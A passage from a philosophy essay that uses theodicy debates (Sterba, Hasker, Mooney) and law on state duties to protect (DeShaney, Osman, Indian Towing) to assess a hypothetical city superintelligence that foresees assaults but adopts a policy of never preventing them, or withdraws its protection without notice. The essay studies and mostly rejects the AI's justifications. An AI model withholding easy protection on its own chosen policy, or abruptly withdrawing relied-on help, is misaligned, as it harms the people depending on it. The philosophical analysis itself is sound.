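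"As needed" roughly means that nobody else will prevent the harm. The requirement about unwanted goods covers goods that could not exist without the wrong. For example, nobody can console a rape victim unless there has been a rape, and Sterba thinks that anyone offered this opportunity would morally prefer that God had prevented the rape. The last requirement covers goods that God could provide in some other way.

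Sterba argues that if God existed, he would necessarily meet these requirements, and horrendous consequences of immoral acts would not occur with his permission. Such consequences occur all around us, so Sterba concludes that God does not exist. In the city, nobody doubts that the superintelligence exists, so the same reasoning implies that it is acting wrongly. The first requirement is enough to show this, because a woman has a right not to be stabbed, and the superintelligence could easily warn her without violating anybody's rights.

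### The state and the teacher

Sterba compares God with a just and powerful state, which restricts the less important freedoms of would-be attackers to protect the more important freedoms of their victims. God would let people imagine, intend and even begin serious wrongs, and would stop only the final step that does the grave harm. Ekstrom agrees that God's existence is incompatible with the evil in the world, but finds this picture puzzling. A state has to deal with people as they are, whereas God makes them and could have given them a different psychology, so Ekstrom asks why he would make people who want to commit atrocities and then interfere at the last moment. This is a good objection to comparing God with a state, but it doesn't apply to the superintelligence, which also has to deal with people as they are.

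Hasker (2020), in *James Sterba's New Argument from Evil*, objects that a secular state isn't expected to care much about its citizens' moral and spiritual development, and that we would rightly refuse to give any human government power like God's. The superintelligence hasn't been asked to look after people's spiritual development either. Its power is more worrying than God's, but it already has that power, and using a little of it to send a warning adds hardly any danger.

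Mark Johnston gave Sterba an example that resembles the city more closely. A sixteen-year-old buys a baseball bat and beats a schoolmate, who never fully recovers. The attacker's parents had decided not to supervise him strictly, and a teacher who could have intervened watched and did nothing. Johnston thinks that the teacher permitted the beating, but that the parents permitted only their son's freedom from close supervision. Sterba agrees, but says that if the parents were standing next to the teacher during the beating and did nothing, they would be even more negligent than the teacher, even though their earlier decision was reasonable. Sterba says that God would always be in the position of someone who is standing there and knows what is happening.

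The superintelligence is also in this position, because it sees each assault coming. It could use the parents' excuse only if it had given up watching.

### Are there exceptions?

Hasker doubts that the first requirement holds without exception. His main counterexample is a dictator who starts a war of aggression and loses, after huge numbers of people have suffered and died. An angry mob surrounds his palace. If everyone has a right to be spared the horrendous consequences of immoral acts, then anyone who could easily fly the dictator to a comfortable refuge would seem to owe him that rescue.

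Sterba replied that the dictator has no right to be spared this punishment. Hasker thinks this reply badly weakens the requirement, because it now applies only after someone has shown that the victim has a right to protection. Sterba (2021), in *Sixteen Contributors*, answers that the crowd's punishment is morally justified, so it isn't the kind of consequence he had in mind, and he reports that Hasker accepts this. Whether or not this answer saves the requirement, the dispute makes little difference in the city, where nearly all the victims of assaults plainly have a right not to be attacked.

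Hasker is also suspicious because the requirement would apply constantly to an omnipotent being but rarely to people, since preventing serious evil usually takes them time, effort or risk. He suggests that Sterba may have designed it to be used against God. But any duty to act only when acting is easy will apply more often to an agent who can act more easily. A rule that people should lend a ladder to a neighbour whose house is on fire applies only to people who have ladders, and this doesn't make it a rule against ladder owners.

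Hasker thinks theists would accept at most a prima facie duty, one that holds unless something else outweighs it. That is too weak for Sterba, who wants a strict proof that God does not exist. But it would still be a problem for the superintelligence, which, like any agent claiming an exception, would have to show what outweighs its duty to warn each victim.

Bruce Russell, who has long argued that evil makes God's existence improbable, makes a similar objection in *A Dilemma for Sterba* (2022), that Sterba's requirements are not necessary truths. If Sterba revises them until they are, he has to show that no good logically requires God to allow horrendous wrongs. Sceptical theists, who think we should not expect to understand God's reasons, would reply that there may be such goods we don't know about. Sterba could then argue only that these goods are unlikely. Russell concludes that Sterba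 has either an unsound proof or a weak argument from evidence. Sterba attributes their disagreement to a misunderstanding of the requirement about goods available in other ways, which he means to hold without exception.

Russell seems right that unknown goods are hard to rule out completely, but nobody needs a logical proof to conclude that a bystander behaved badly. The sceptical theists' reply also depends on God's having perfect knowledge and on our having some other reason to trust him. A superintelligence may know a great deal that people don't, but it is not all-knowing, its goodness is in doubt, and it can tell the citizens its reasons. If it says they couldn't understand those reasons, they have little reason to believe it.

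### What would happen to choice?

Hasker thinks God has a responsibility, left out of the first requirement, to maintain a world where people can and must make morally significant choices. If every seriously harmful act failed, people could no longer choose to commit one, and bystanders would lose much of their motivation to help, because they could count on God to do it.

Sterba argues that God could leave people a reason to help by preventing only part of the harm when they fail to. In his example, you are standing close to a small boy when kidnappers come for him. You could scream or pull him away, but you remember that God has helped before, so you do nothing. The kidnappers drive off, and many miles away a patrol car stops them for a broken tail light. The police free the boy before he is killed, but the kidnappers have already terrorised him. Over time, you learn that things turn out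 worse when you don't help.

Hasker replies that God would be running a "moral kindergarten", in which children squabble over toys and an adult steps in before anyone gets hurt. He also poses a dilemma about the boy's terror. If it is a significant harm, God has violated the first requirement by allowing it. If it isn't, bystanders don't have much reason to prevent it. This is a good objection to the original wording, which covers significant harms as well as horrendous ones. Sterba has since revised the requirements in response, and the one about goods available in other ways now mentions only especially horrendous consequences. The revision removes the contradiction, since God may now leave the boy frightened, but the boy's parents might well still ask why God did not stop the car sooner.

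Reichenbach (2021), in *On James Sterba's refutation of theistic arguments to justify suffering*, argues that Sterba's principles, applied consistently, have no stable stopping point short of God removing all moral and natural evils, which would leave people too little room and too little knowledge to make moral decisions. But people draw lines of this kind all the time, even if an omnipotent ruler of the universe might find it hard to justify stopping at any particular point. Ambulance services send crews to heart attacks and not to hangovers, and nobody treats disputes about the cases in between as a reason to abolish the service.

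Marilie Coetsee has a related worry that wrongdoers whose attempts always failed would eventually be unable even to intend the gravest wrongs. Sterba asks us to imagine a just state so successful at preventing such wrongs that hardly anybody could still intend them. He doesn't think good citizens would complain that the state had gone too far, and that seems right. Most people now live in places where nobody could seriously plan to open a slave market, and few of them feel less free because of it.

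Collins (2022), in *Major Gaps in Sterba's New Atheological Argument from Evil*, worries more about people knowing that they are being watched. If God stopped every stabbing, the news would be full of miracles, and people would always be aware that God was watching, even when they made small decisions. Collins compares this to driving with a police car in the mirror, when it becomes hard to keep to the speed limit simply because it is right. A mother who implanted cameras and a device for controlling her son's body under his skin would have a similar effect on him, even if she promised to use the device only to keep him out of serious trouble.

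Much of this has already happened in the city, as with privacy, because the citizens know that the superintelligence sees them and could stop them. Warnings would remind them of it more often. That is a reason to intervene discreetly, but it doesn't seem a strong enough reason to let somebody be stabbed.

Hasker also objects that if God kept stopping natural disasters as well as crimes, nature would become so irregular that people could not learn how it works or plan around it. He quotes John Hick's picture of a world in which a murderer's knife turns to paper and a falling child floats to the ground. The objection depends on God's having to work miracles, whereas a superintelligence could lock a door or send a patrol car without changing the laws of nature.

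Whether an artificial agent can appeal to people's choice as a reason not to prevent wrongs depends on who is responsible for their moral development. Hasker himself says that human governments have no duty to maintain an environment for moral development, except that they should not excessively restrict their citizens' choices. God might have such a duty if he made people so that they would develop morally. The superintelligence did not make people, so its appeal would have to rest on the value that citizens place on being able to choose, and they may not want it to protect other people's freedom to attack them.

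Janusz Salamon offers a reason for not intervening that might apply more easily to the superintelligence. He thinks that God has given humanity as a whole complete sovereignty over the world, which is possible only if God never prevents any evil. Sterba replies that when one person suppresses another's freedom, the two are not exercising sovereignty together. A sovereign people also seems free to ask for help. If the citizens voted to have the superintelligence warn victims, respect for their self-government would be a reason to send the warnings.

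### Would the victims consent?

Coetsee's main reply to Sterba, in *In Answer to the Pauline Principle* (2022), is that victims might reasonably consent to the suffering God permitted if he had no other way to secure some greater good or prevent a greater evil, and if he also compensated them with comforts in heaven. One such good might be a morally significant form of free will.

Sterba answers that God could give everyone the greatest good, the opportunity to be friends with him, without permitting horrendous wrongs. If God could offer his friendship only by permitting them, he would not be perfectly free to offer it, and so would not be all-powerful. Victims in heaven would know that God could have offered it without the wrongs, so it would be unreasonable for them to consent to his permitting them. This answer works if the greater good is available without the wrongs. But omnipotence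 is usually thought not to include doing what is logically impossible, and Coetsee argues that some goods might logically require the suffering. Sterba's argument that friendship with God doesn't require it seems better than his argument that no good does.

Collins describes other ways in which consent might matter. Perhaps we existed before our lives on earth, as the early Christian theologian Origen thought, and perhaps we agreed then to be born into a dangerous world without knowing who we would be. Or perhaps victims will approve later, once they know what came of their suffering. To show that later approval can be enough, Collins imagines two sisters, Jane and Kate, who are both in a coma. Jane would almost certainly win an Olympic gold medal if she received one of Kate's kidneys, but without it she would lack the stamina. Kate would suffer for a month and then recover fully. Their parents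 must decide within a day, and they know that Kate, who loves her sister and is a convinced utilitarian, would be angry with them for refusing. Collins thinks they may approve the transplant, even if Kate wakes up with temporary brain damage and refuses because she can't understand what is at stake.

Many people would disagree about the operation in the second version. Even in the first, the parents may guess what Kate wants because she is unconscious and they know her well. The citizens are awake, so the superintelligence could ask each of them whether they would like a warning when someone is about to attack them, and it would be surprising if many said no. If it defended its silence by predicting that they would approve if they understood more, as Kate's parents could say about her, it would have to be right about every victim, including those who die. Coetsee's God can explain his reasons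 to the dead in heaven and compensate them there, but a superintelligence cannot.

### Does God have duties like ours?

Sterba's argument fails if what is always wrong for human beings might not be wrong for God. Flannagan argues for this possibility from divine command theory, on which our moral duties are God's commands. A lawgiver has to consider that the people who will follow his laws are selfish and make mistakes. It might be best to forbid them to permit harm for the sake of a greater good, because they would misjudge the good or use it as an excuse. A perfectly good and wise lawgiver would not need this rule for himself. George Berkeley held in 1712 that moral rules aim at the general good of mankind, but that people must follow them even when breaking one would do more good in a particular case.

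This reply depends on God's perfect knowledge and goodness. A superintelligence might misjudge far less often than people, but its mistakes could be much larger, and nobody could be sure it was unselfish. A rule designed for fallible agents would therefore suit it.

Collins suggests that God may have rights over us because he creates and sustains us, much as parents may make decisions for their children that they may not make for other adults. People say that a doctor has no right to "play God" by letting a patient die, which seems to imply that God does have the right. But parents have more authority over their children partly because they have to protect them, so the comparison with parents may support Sterba more than Collins. The superintelligence couldn't claim a creator's rights in any case, since humans created it.

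Other philosophers deny that God has any moral obligations to creatures. Mooney lists Marilyn Adams and Hugh McCann among them. Adams thinks God's goodness requires him to give each person a life that is good on the whole and to defeat any horrendous evils within it by making them part of something good in that person's own life. But she doesn't think this limits what God may permissibly do. Mark Murphy argues that an absolutely perfect being need not be morally good, and Brian Davies argues that God is good but not morally good. If any of them is right, Sterba's first premise is false, because God could exist without having to meet the requirements.

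Sterba replies that the overwhelming majority of theists want to regard God as a moral agent, and he defers to Ekstrom for a fuller answer to Murphy. *What Can God Do?* (2022) also defends his argument against the objection that its moral requirements may not apply to God. The number of theists who hold a view doesn't settle whether God has duties, but Sterba's account of where such duties would come from is a better argument. He thinks God has no obligations before creation, because nobody exists to benefit or harm, but must afterward benefit and protect the people he has made, because they have needs. Similarly, people wrong nobody by not having a child, but once they have one, they must look after it.

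The superintelligence cannot claim exemption from duties on these grounds, because it isn't perfect and the people it lets others attack existed before it did. Someone might argue instead that it has no duties because it is only a machine and no more a moral agent than a lift is. If so, the people who run it have the duties, and they, rather than the machine, must justify its policy of standing by.

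### Two buttons

Mooney develops an argument like Sterba's and then tries to answer it on behalf of theists. It relies on what he calls side constraints, which in his usage include bars on allowing evil as well as on doing it. His example comes from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which respectable parents torture their five-year-old daughter and shut her in a freezing outdoor toilet all night. Mooney thinks that a bystander may not leave her there for the sake of a greater good, though perhaps he may if this is the only way to prevent something at least as bad. The argument has three premises:

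1. There are robust side constraints on permitting horrendous evils.
2. If there are, God must respect them.
3. If God must respect them, no theodicy can succeed.

The conclusion is that no theodicy can succeed. The third premise looks plausible because most theodicies say that God permits evil for the sake of greater goods, and the constraints make that much harder to justify. The constraints might still let God choose the lesser of two horrors, but it is hard to imagine how an omnipotent being would face that choice, and God could have avoided it by creating nothing. Mooney accepts the first premise and sets aside the view that God has no obligations, though he is sometimes sympathetic to it. He argues that the third premise is false as far as side constraints go, because God can create and sustain our world without violating any of them.

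Suppose you have a button that will set off a big bang and eventually produce a universe much like ours, with murders and earthquakes as well as love and music. Mooney thinks you may press it, and that this is clear if everyone there goes to heaven afterwards. But pressing the button is a cause of every murder in that universe, so why isn't it forbidden?

Mooney rejects the explanation that the universe is valuable enough to outweigh the constraint against killing. The argument adapts a case of Thomson's, in which you can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a large man in front of it. Most people think you may not push him. Suppose instead that you can press one of two buttons, each of which creates a universe. Button A creates one in which a large man falls in front of a trolley and dies, which saves five people. Button B creates one in which he doesn't fall and the five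 die. Mooney thinks you may press either. The value of a universe can't be what permits you to press A, because you could have created a universe without the man's death by pressing B.

He thinks the constraints don't apply here because the link between pressing the button and each death is too indirect. If you introduce two friends who then marry and have a daughter, you are one of the causes of everything that happens to her. But if she breaks her leg, you haven't injured her, and when she dies, you haven't killed her. David Lewis made the same point about the Big Bang, which he thought was a cause of every death but didn't kill anyone. Lewis suggested that an action counts as killing only if the causal chain leading to the death would have survived most changes in the circumstances.

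Mooney is not convinced by this account. Lewis thought that you can kill through a causal chain if you can predict where it leads. But if God showed you the whole of Sally's life, including her death in old age, you still would not kill her by introducing her parents to each other.

The example is convincing partly because everyone dies sooner or later. If the vision had shown one of your friends murdering the other a week after you introduced them, "I only introduced them" would be a much worse excuse. Much of what the superintelligence foresees is like this, because it knows who will be attacked and when. Indirectness also excuses only what an agent sets in motion, so it doesn't excuse an agent that sees a man waiting in a doorway to attack a woman and doesn't warn her.

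Because God also sustains the world, Mooney imagines a second button, which you have to hold down to keep the laws of nature operating. You hold it for billions of years, and one night you are standing near the little girl and could rescue her without letting go. Mooney thinks that you ought to, but that if you don't, you merely allow the abuse and do not join her parents in committing it. He suggests that Woollard's account explains why, if we treat the continued operation of the laws as a mere condition of what happens, since it is the normal state of things and adds nothing to the world. A referee objected that the laws might count as a mere condition only because people can't control them, whereas God can. Mooney replies that the person holding the button controls them too.

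A built agent can use this part of the argument to support its claim that it does no harm by running the traffic lights for everybody. But the argument shows only that the superintelligence allows the assaults. Mooney thinks that the person with the button has a duty to rescue the girl, so he has to explain why God has no such duty.

Mooney draws on Woollard's idea that limits on our duties to help let our bodies and belongings be our own. He doesn't think God has a body, but he thinks the created world belongs to God. It also depends on God far more deeply than a person's possessions depend on her, since nothing could exist without him. Mooney proposes that God's duties to help are correspondingly limited, so that God need not intervene in the world beyond sustaining its laws. He calls this proposal speculative and ambitious. It doesn't explain why a perfect being would not help anyway,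 so Mooney returns to greater goods, suggesting that they might come from God's restraint in general and not from each person's suffering.

This idea seems to have little force here, as with other agents that give up nothing by helping, because the world would belong to God just as much after he saved the girl. The girl's body also belongs to her. Mooney thinks it can belong to God as well, just as a child's body may belong both to the child and to her parents. The comparison is unfortunate, because the girl's parents are the ones torturing her. If her body belongs to them in any sense, they have a stronger duty than a stranger to protect it.

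Even if Mooney is right about God, the superintelligence can't use his argument to justify failing to prevent grave wrongs. On Mooney's own view, the person with the buttons must save the girl even though she made a universe and has kept it going for billions of years. The superintelligence only runs a city's traffic lights, so it has a weaker claim to an exemption than she does.

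## Is non-prevention still mere allowing when it is a deliberate policy?

The superintelligence in the city lets assaults happen because it decided in advance to stop none, not because of an oversight or a lapse. Governments regularly make decisions of this kind. When a government sets a speed limit, a sentence for robbery or the size of a police force, it can often estimate how many people will be hurt under each option without knowing who they will be. If a policy of standing by amounts to more than allowing harm, government decisions should be the clearest examples.

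### Choosing between packages

Sunstein and Vermeule (2006), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that a government can't excuse a harmful policy by calling it an omission. They compare two packages of measures against murder. Package A contains imprisonment, life sentences and programmes to keep released prisoners from reoffending. Package B adds the death penalty. If the death penalty deters murder, more people will be murdered under A. Because a government must have some package, leaving the existing laws alone is also a choice. Sunstein and Vermeule therefore doubt that it makes sense to describe B as an act and A as a failure to act.

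Sunstein and Vermeule also imagine an absolute monarch who defines murder, fixes the limits of self-defence and sets the sentences. When her subjects kill one another, she refuses to introduce a harsher penalty on the grounds that, as a private person, she is free not to intervene. Sunstein and Vermeule call this farcical. Her own rules help determine how many of her subjects die, so she can't justify the refusal by appealing to her freedom as a private person, though she may have other good reasons for it.

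Sunstein and Vermeule's main example depends on evidence that executions deter murder. A study of 3,054 American counties between 1977 and 1996 estimated that each execution prevented eighteen murders on average. If that is right, a state that refuses to execute a murderer in effect condemns eighteen other people. Sunstein and Vermeule add that most philosophers who believe in constraints let them give way when enough lives are at stake, and that many would start to waver at about eighteen. They argue that, on these assumptions, capital punishment may be obligatory.

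They did not claim that the estimate was correct, and there were already reasons to doubt it. Two other studies put the number of murders prevented at fourteen and five. Joanna Shepherd found a deterrent effect in only six of twenty-seven states, and in thirteen of the others executions seemed to increase the number of murders. In the same issue of the journal, John Donohue and Justin Wolfers showed that modest changes to the statistical models could remove the effect or reverse it. Sunstein himself wrote with Wolfers in 2008 that the data did not establish a deterrent effect. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the studies did not show whether capital punishment raises the murder rate, lowers it or has no effect on it.

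The argument for executions has therefore lost its factual premise, but the claim about governments doesn't depend on that premise. Part of that claim is that a government can't avoid choosing. This shows that its inaction is deliberate, but not that it does more than allow harm. Anyone who knows about a danger has to choose what to do about it. The mountain rescue worker also chooses to drive on, and leaving Charlie in the path of the boulder is still different from pushing the boulder at him.

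Sunstein and Vermeule argue more convincingly that the usual reasons for treating acts and omissions differently don't apply to officials. The first reason is that people who do harm tend to be more vicious than people who fail to help, but this matters little when evaluating a policy. The second is that a general duty to help would restrict private people's liberty, but officials can't complain that citizens restrict their liberty by asking them to act against rape or domestic violence. The third is that a legal system would struggle to assess everything that private people fail to do, especially as many of them are busy helping somebody else. Sunstein and Vermeule think this difficulty does little to excuse an agency for not enforcing a law against pollution.

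This is a good argument against giving governments an option to allow harm. It has much less bearing on the constraint against doing harm. If Quinn and Woollard are right that a person's body belongs to her, her claim to it holds against the government too. So a government that stands by can still be merely allowing harm, but it can't use the excuse available to a private person with something to lose.

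Sunstein and Vermeule also point out that people decide whether to commit murder partly in the light of what the government will do about it. Although the superintelligence is not a monarch and didn't write the city's laws, its announcement could similarly embolden attackers. If the announcement raised the number of assaults from 10,000 a year to 10,500, the superintelligence would only be allowing the 10,000, but it would have helped to bring about the other 500, which it could have avoided by saying nothing.

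### Does a state have intentions?

In *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, the law professor Steiker (2005) accepts that governments have special moral duties, but objects that Sunstein and Vermeule apply a point about regulation to punishment. A state that executes a man kills him on purpose, whereas a state that punishes murder too lightly at most knows that more murders will follow. Steiker argues that to treat these alike, Sunstein and Vermeule have to give up the distinction between purposeful and merely knowing wrongdoing as well as the one between acts and omissions. She also thinks that an execution can be unjust as a punishment, which is a different wrong from killing in general.

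She warns that their reasoning could oblige a state to use punishments more brutal than execution, or to harm innocent members of an offender's family, if this would prevent enough suffering. *Killing in Good Conscience* similarly objects that the same logic would justify other injustices by the state. These objections seem right to me, but they don't help the superintelligence, because they concern what a state may do to one person to protect others. The superintelligence could protect people by warning them, without doing anything to anybody, so the two sides would have little to disagree about in the city.

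Steiker's reply relies on a difference between purpose and knowledge. In *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State*, the philosopher David Enoch (2007) thinks this difference has no importance in itself when a state acts, whatever its importance elsewhere. One of his tests is whether a question would be appropriate for someone still deciding what to do. Suppose an official knows how many people will die under each of two policies, and then asks how many of them he will be killing. Enoch finds this question somewhat inappropriate from anyone and particularly so when the state is acting. The official seems to be worrying about his own record when he should be worrying about the people.

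Enoch also discusses whether a state can have intentions at all. If a mental state is anything that plays the right part in making decisions, France may have mental states. If mental states require consciousness, it probably has none. He suspects that people often decide first whether a state is responsible for something and only then attribute an intention to it. This resembles Knobe's finding about the company chairman.

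Enoch recognises that his conclusion is radical. If he is right, a government's intention to kill does not in itself make ordering the terror raid worse than ordering the equally deadly raid on the factory. Many people would take this as a reason to reject his view. He could soften it by agreeing with Bratman that intentions shape other plans, which gives citizens a practical reason to care what their government intends.

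Enoch's argument weakens the superintelligence's defence that it aims at nobody's injury. If its policy is like a state's, proving this gains it little, because it would still have to justify the number of people injured. If not, it may appeal to the difference between intending and foreseeing harm, but it then has to satisfy the rest of the doctrine of double effect.

### Two courts on the duty to protect

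Courts have had to decide when a state violates people's rights by failing to protect them. *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) concerned a Wisconsin boy named Joshua. After repeated reports that his father was beating him, officials took Joshua into care for a few days and then returned him to his father. A social worker visited the home for months and recorded suspicious injuries. In 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage.

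The US Supreme Court held, six to three, that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional right to due process. On the majority's view, the Constitution limits what the state may do to people and does not guarantee them protection from one another. A state must look after people it has locked up, because it has taken away their ability to do so themselves, but Joshua was in his father's custody when he was hurt. The majority also reasoned that by returning him to his father, the state had left him no worse off than if it had never acted.

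This last step involves imagining the agent absent, as Donagan and others did, and it can go wrong in the same way if the agent's presence has displaced other help. Justice William Brennan made this objection in dissent. Wisconsin channelled reports of child abuse to the county's social services department, so a neighbour or doctor who had reported Joshua's injuries would naturally assume the department was handling the matter. Without the department, one of them might have done something else. Sunstein and Vermeule attribute the American rule largely to judges' limited capacity to enforce such duties, and they deny that the rule shields governments from moral criticism.

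The European Court of Human Rights gave a different answer in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A London schoolteacher had become obsessed with one of his pupils. After more than a year of alarming behaviour, much of it known to the police, he shot and wounded the boy and killed the boy's father. The Court held that the right to life requires states to have effective criminal laws and a system for enforcing them. In some circumstances, the state must also protect a particular person. It violates this duty if:

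1. the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from someone else's crimes;
2. they failed to take measures within their powers that, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid the risk.

The Court added that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, since human behaviour is unpredictable and the police must choose how to use their resources. It found that the British police had not violated the duty, because at no point should they have known that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk. In *Z and Others v. United Kingdom* (2001), a case very similar to Joshua DeShaney's, it held that states must also take reasonable steps against ill-treatment they know about. Social services had known for years that four children were suffering severe neglect and abuse at home,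 and the Court found that the state had violated the children's rights.

The superintelligence would fail the *Osman* test. It knows which man will attack which woman, and when, and it could warn her, lock a door or send a patrol car with negligible burden. The Court made allowances for unpredictable behaviour and scarce resources, but the superintelligence can predict the assaults and has capacity to spare. The test would require it to warn the woman, as would Sterba's just state. The test would not require it to lock a man in his flat because of a forecast, since the Court also said that the police must respect other people's rights.

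*Osman* applies to states, which have undertaken to secure people's rights, and the superintelligence has made no such undertaking. A city that operated it would be more exposed, because the victim's lawyers could argue that the authorities ought to have known whatever their machine knew, since they needed only to ask it for the names. The machine's policy of non-prevention would probably be a weak defence for the city.

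*Osman* also distinguishes the general duty to maintain laws and police from the duty to protect a particular person. A state can satisfy the first and still violate the second. A good policing policy would not have excused a failure to warn a woman whom the police knew to be in immediate danger.

### A rule and its cases

The superintelligence might concede that it has no good reason to allow any particular assault, but claim to have a good reason for its policy. Some rules do seem to work this way. If priests broke the secrecy of confession whenever that would do more good than harm, people would stop confessing, so a priest may have to keep silent even when speaking would be better.

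Peter van Inwagen and William Hasker have defended God with arguments of this form. Oliveira's *God and gratuitous evil* (2023) counts them among a growing number of authors who think a perfect God could permit gratuitous evils, meaning evils he has no justifying reason to allow. Their arguments may also apply to agents far weaker than God. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil* notes, a deity well short of omnipotence faces much the same challenge if it knew about particular evils and could have prevented them.

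Van Inwagen begins his argument with a man sentenced to ten years for assault who, near the end of his term, asks an official to release him a day early. Ten years less a day would deter others just as well as ten years, so the official seems to have no good reason to refuse. But the same reasoning applies to the day before, and an official who always accepted it would end up releasing him at the start of his sentence. The official has to draw a line somewhere, even though there is no reason to prefer that line to one a day earlier.

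Van Inwagen says the same about horrors. In his story, human beings have separated themselves from God, and God allows some horrors so that they will understand what life apart from him is like and want to return. If he prevented every horror, nobody would learn this. But he could have prevented any particular horror without spoiling the plan, because there is no minimum number of horrors that would achieve its purpose. He has to stop preventing them somewhere, so some victims suffer horrors that were not individually needed.

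The claim that there is no smallest number of horrors that is enough makes more sense as a claim about vagueness. "Enough" has no precise boundary, just as no exact number of raindrops is the fewest that could keep a country fertile. Taken literally, the claim can't be right, because if some whole number of horrors is enough and zero is not, there must be a smallest number that is enough.

But vague words have clear cases. A week is too short a sentence for a serious assault and fifty years is too long, and not knowing the perfect sentence doesn't entitle an official to keep a man in prison for life. Van Inwagen's argument might excuse an agent that permitted 100 assaults when 99 would have been enough, but not one that permitted 10,000 when 100 were clearly plenty. The superintelligence prevents nothing, so it has not drawn a line and can't appeal to the difficulty of drawing one. In van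 Inwagen's story, horrors also serve as lessons, but a superintelligence would find it hard to permit assaults for that reason without using the victims as a means.

Hasker (1992) argues that God has a reason to permit some pointless evils, those that serve no greater good, because people must be able to see that what they do can make things worse. If God prevented all such evils and everybody knew it, a man planning a robbery could reason that any robbery God let him commit would leave the world no worse. A witness could reason the same way and walk past. Oliveira cites Hasker's remark that some solutions to the problem of evil "undermine the seriousness of morality".

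Oliveira raises a related problem. If God has a justifying reason to allow each evil, it seems that we would have one too, and then we would be justified in allowing every evil that happens. He thinks several standard explanations of evil don't avoid this result.

Both arguments are a problem for a superintelligence that claims to permit only useful assaults. A police officer who came across a permitted assault would have to wonder whether to interrupt it. But Hasker's argument doesn't support permitting all assaults. An agent could stop as many assaults as it can and admit that it missed some. Similarly, ambulance crews save many people, and nobody concludes that the patients they fail to save died for the best.

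Another question is what the superintelligence could tell a victim. Oliveira imagines God telling someone that he loves her, knew what would happen, could have prevented it, had no justification for permitting this particular evil, and still did nothing. He finds it hard to believe that a perfect being could say this. The priest can at least tell the shopkeeper he didn't warn that his duty of secrecy applied to that robbery as much as to any other. An agent that draws an arbitrary line has no such reason to give the people it leaves unprotected.

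### A thousand assaults, with and without names

Whether a rule can justify the harm it permits also depends on what the agent knows when it applies the rule. Suppose the superintelligence adopts the rule that it will never look inside private homes. The city has a million residents, and over the next year the rule will permit about 1,000 assaults that watching the homes would have prevented. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each assault does its victim 1,000 units of harm and that privacy at home is worth 2 units a year to each resident. Over the year, the rule permits about 1,000,000 units of harm and protects privacy worth 2,000,000 units.

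The rule is easy to defend if nobody knows who the victims will be. On average, each resident accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 units, an expected loss of 1, in return for a certain gain of 2. Most people would have reason to agree to the rule, though not those whose risk is far above average.

Now suppose the superintelligence keeps out of people's homes but can work out from what it sees in the street exactly who the 1,000 victims will be.

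| | Victims unknown | Victims known by name |
|---|---|---|
| Each resident's chance of being assaulted | 1 in 1,000 | Certain for 1,000 people, none for 999,000 |
| Expected result for each resident | Gain of 1 | Loss of 998 for 1,000 people, gain of 2 for 999,000 |
| Total for the city | Gain of 1,000,000 | Gain of 1,000,000 |

The totals are the same, but the superintelligence can no longer tell each resident that she will probably benefit, because it knows which ones will not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the similar point that a billion units of natural evil would be much less troubling if they were spread evenly over trillions of very happy people than if they all fell on one innocent person.

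Knowing the victims' names matters because it changes what it would take to save them. Without the names, the superintelligence can prevent the 1,000 assaults only by watching every home, which would do 2,000,000 units of harm to prevent 1,000,000, whereas with the names it can send 1,000 messages and still respect the rule. Sunstein and Vermeule would probably resist giving the names much weight. They think it morally irrelevant that a government can't identify a policy's victims in advance, and they regard people's neglect of "statistical" deaths as a mistake in thinking. They are surely right that an unidentified victim matters as much as an identified one, but that doesn't reduce the harm that watching every home would do.

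Let $h$ be the harm of an assault to its victim and $c$ the total cost to everybody else of one warning, including any loss of trust in the rule. A warning is worth sending when

$$c < h$$

Suppose each warning made the other residents feel slightly more watched, which did them 10 units of harm in total. All 1,000 warnings would then do 10,000 units of harm and prevent 1,000,000. The rule against looking into homes would still be a good rule, but it would not justify silence about what the superintelligence already knew. On these figures, the policy would justify silence only if each warning harmed other people more than the assault would harm its victim.

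In principle, a single warning could destroy everyone's confidence that their homes are private. The loss would then be 2,000,000 units, and the superintelligence should send no warnings, even though each would save somebody. The secrecy of confession may be like this, because people might stop confessing after one betrayal. It is hard to believe that a warning would have the same effect, especially if residents could choose in advance whether to receive one.

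### When people have come to rely on protection

A superintelligence that used to patrol the city has more reason to prevent assaults than a newcomer does. A hypothetical case can separate the harm it merely allows from the harm its withdrawal adds. Suppose the city had a police force and 10,000 assaults a year before the superintelligence arrived. Over ten years of its protection, assaults fell to 500 a year, and the council disbanded the police because they had so little to do. The superintelligence then adopts its policy of not intervening and stops overnight. The next year there are 15,000 assaults, 5,000 more than before it arrived.

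McMahan's test for withdrawn aid implies that the superintelligence merely allows all 15,000, because it provided the protection, which needed its continued effort. This seems right for the 10,000 or so that would have happened if nobody had built it. But the other 5,000 happen because the city has no police, and it has no police because the superintelligence had been doing their work. As a group, the residents are worse off than if it had never helped them. The majority in *DeShaney* said this was not true of Joshua.

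American courts have recognised a duty in cases like this even when nobody had to offer protection in the first place. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tugboat ran aground after the light failed in a lighthouse that the US Coast Guard ran on an island off Louisiana. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard had not been obliged to operate the light, but once it had led sailors to rely on it, it had to take care to keep it working or to warn them that it had failed. Sailors who rely on a light come closer to the shore than they would if they knew there was none.

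On this account, the superintelligence owes notice before it withdraws. If it announced its withdrawal two years ahead and helped the city recruit and train new officers, the number of assaults might return to about 10,000, and nobody would be worse off for having trusted it. It would still have to explain why it allowed those 10,000 when it could easily stop them. If it stopped without notice, it could not use the excuse that its help had been voluntary, because the Coast Guard's help was voluntary too.

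The council shares the blame if it disbanded the police against advice. If the superintelligence had told the council every year that it might stop preventing assaults, the council took a risk with residents' safety by disbanding the police. But a superintelligence that can forecast individual assaults could also forecast what the council would do. If it saw the police force shrinking and said nothing, it let the city come to depend on protection it was not committed to providing.

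If the superintelligence had never started, nobody would have come to rely on it, and the city would have avoided the 5,000 extra assaults in the year it stopped, but would have suffered about 95,000 more over the previous ten years. The superintelligence could have avoided most of the danger of stopping by insisting that the city keep some officers in training. But while a city can recruit police officers within a year or two, neighbours who have spent ten years assuming that the superintelligence would deal with any trouble may take much longer to start looking out for one another again.

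## Do the reasons for the difference apply to a superintelligence?

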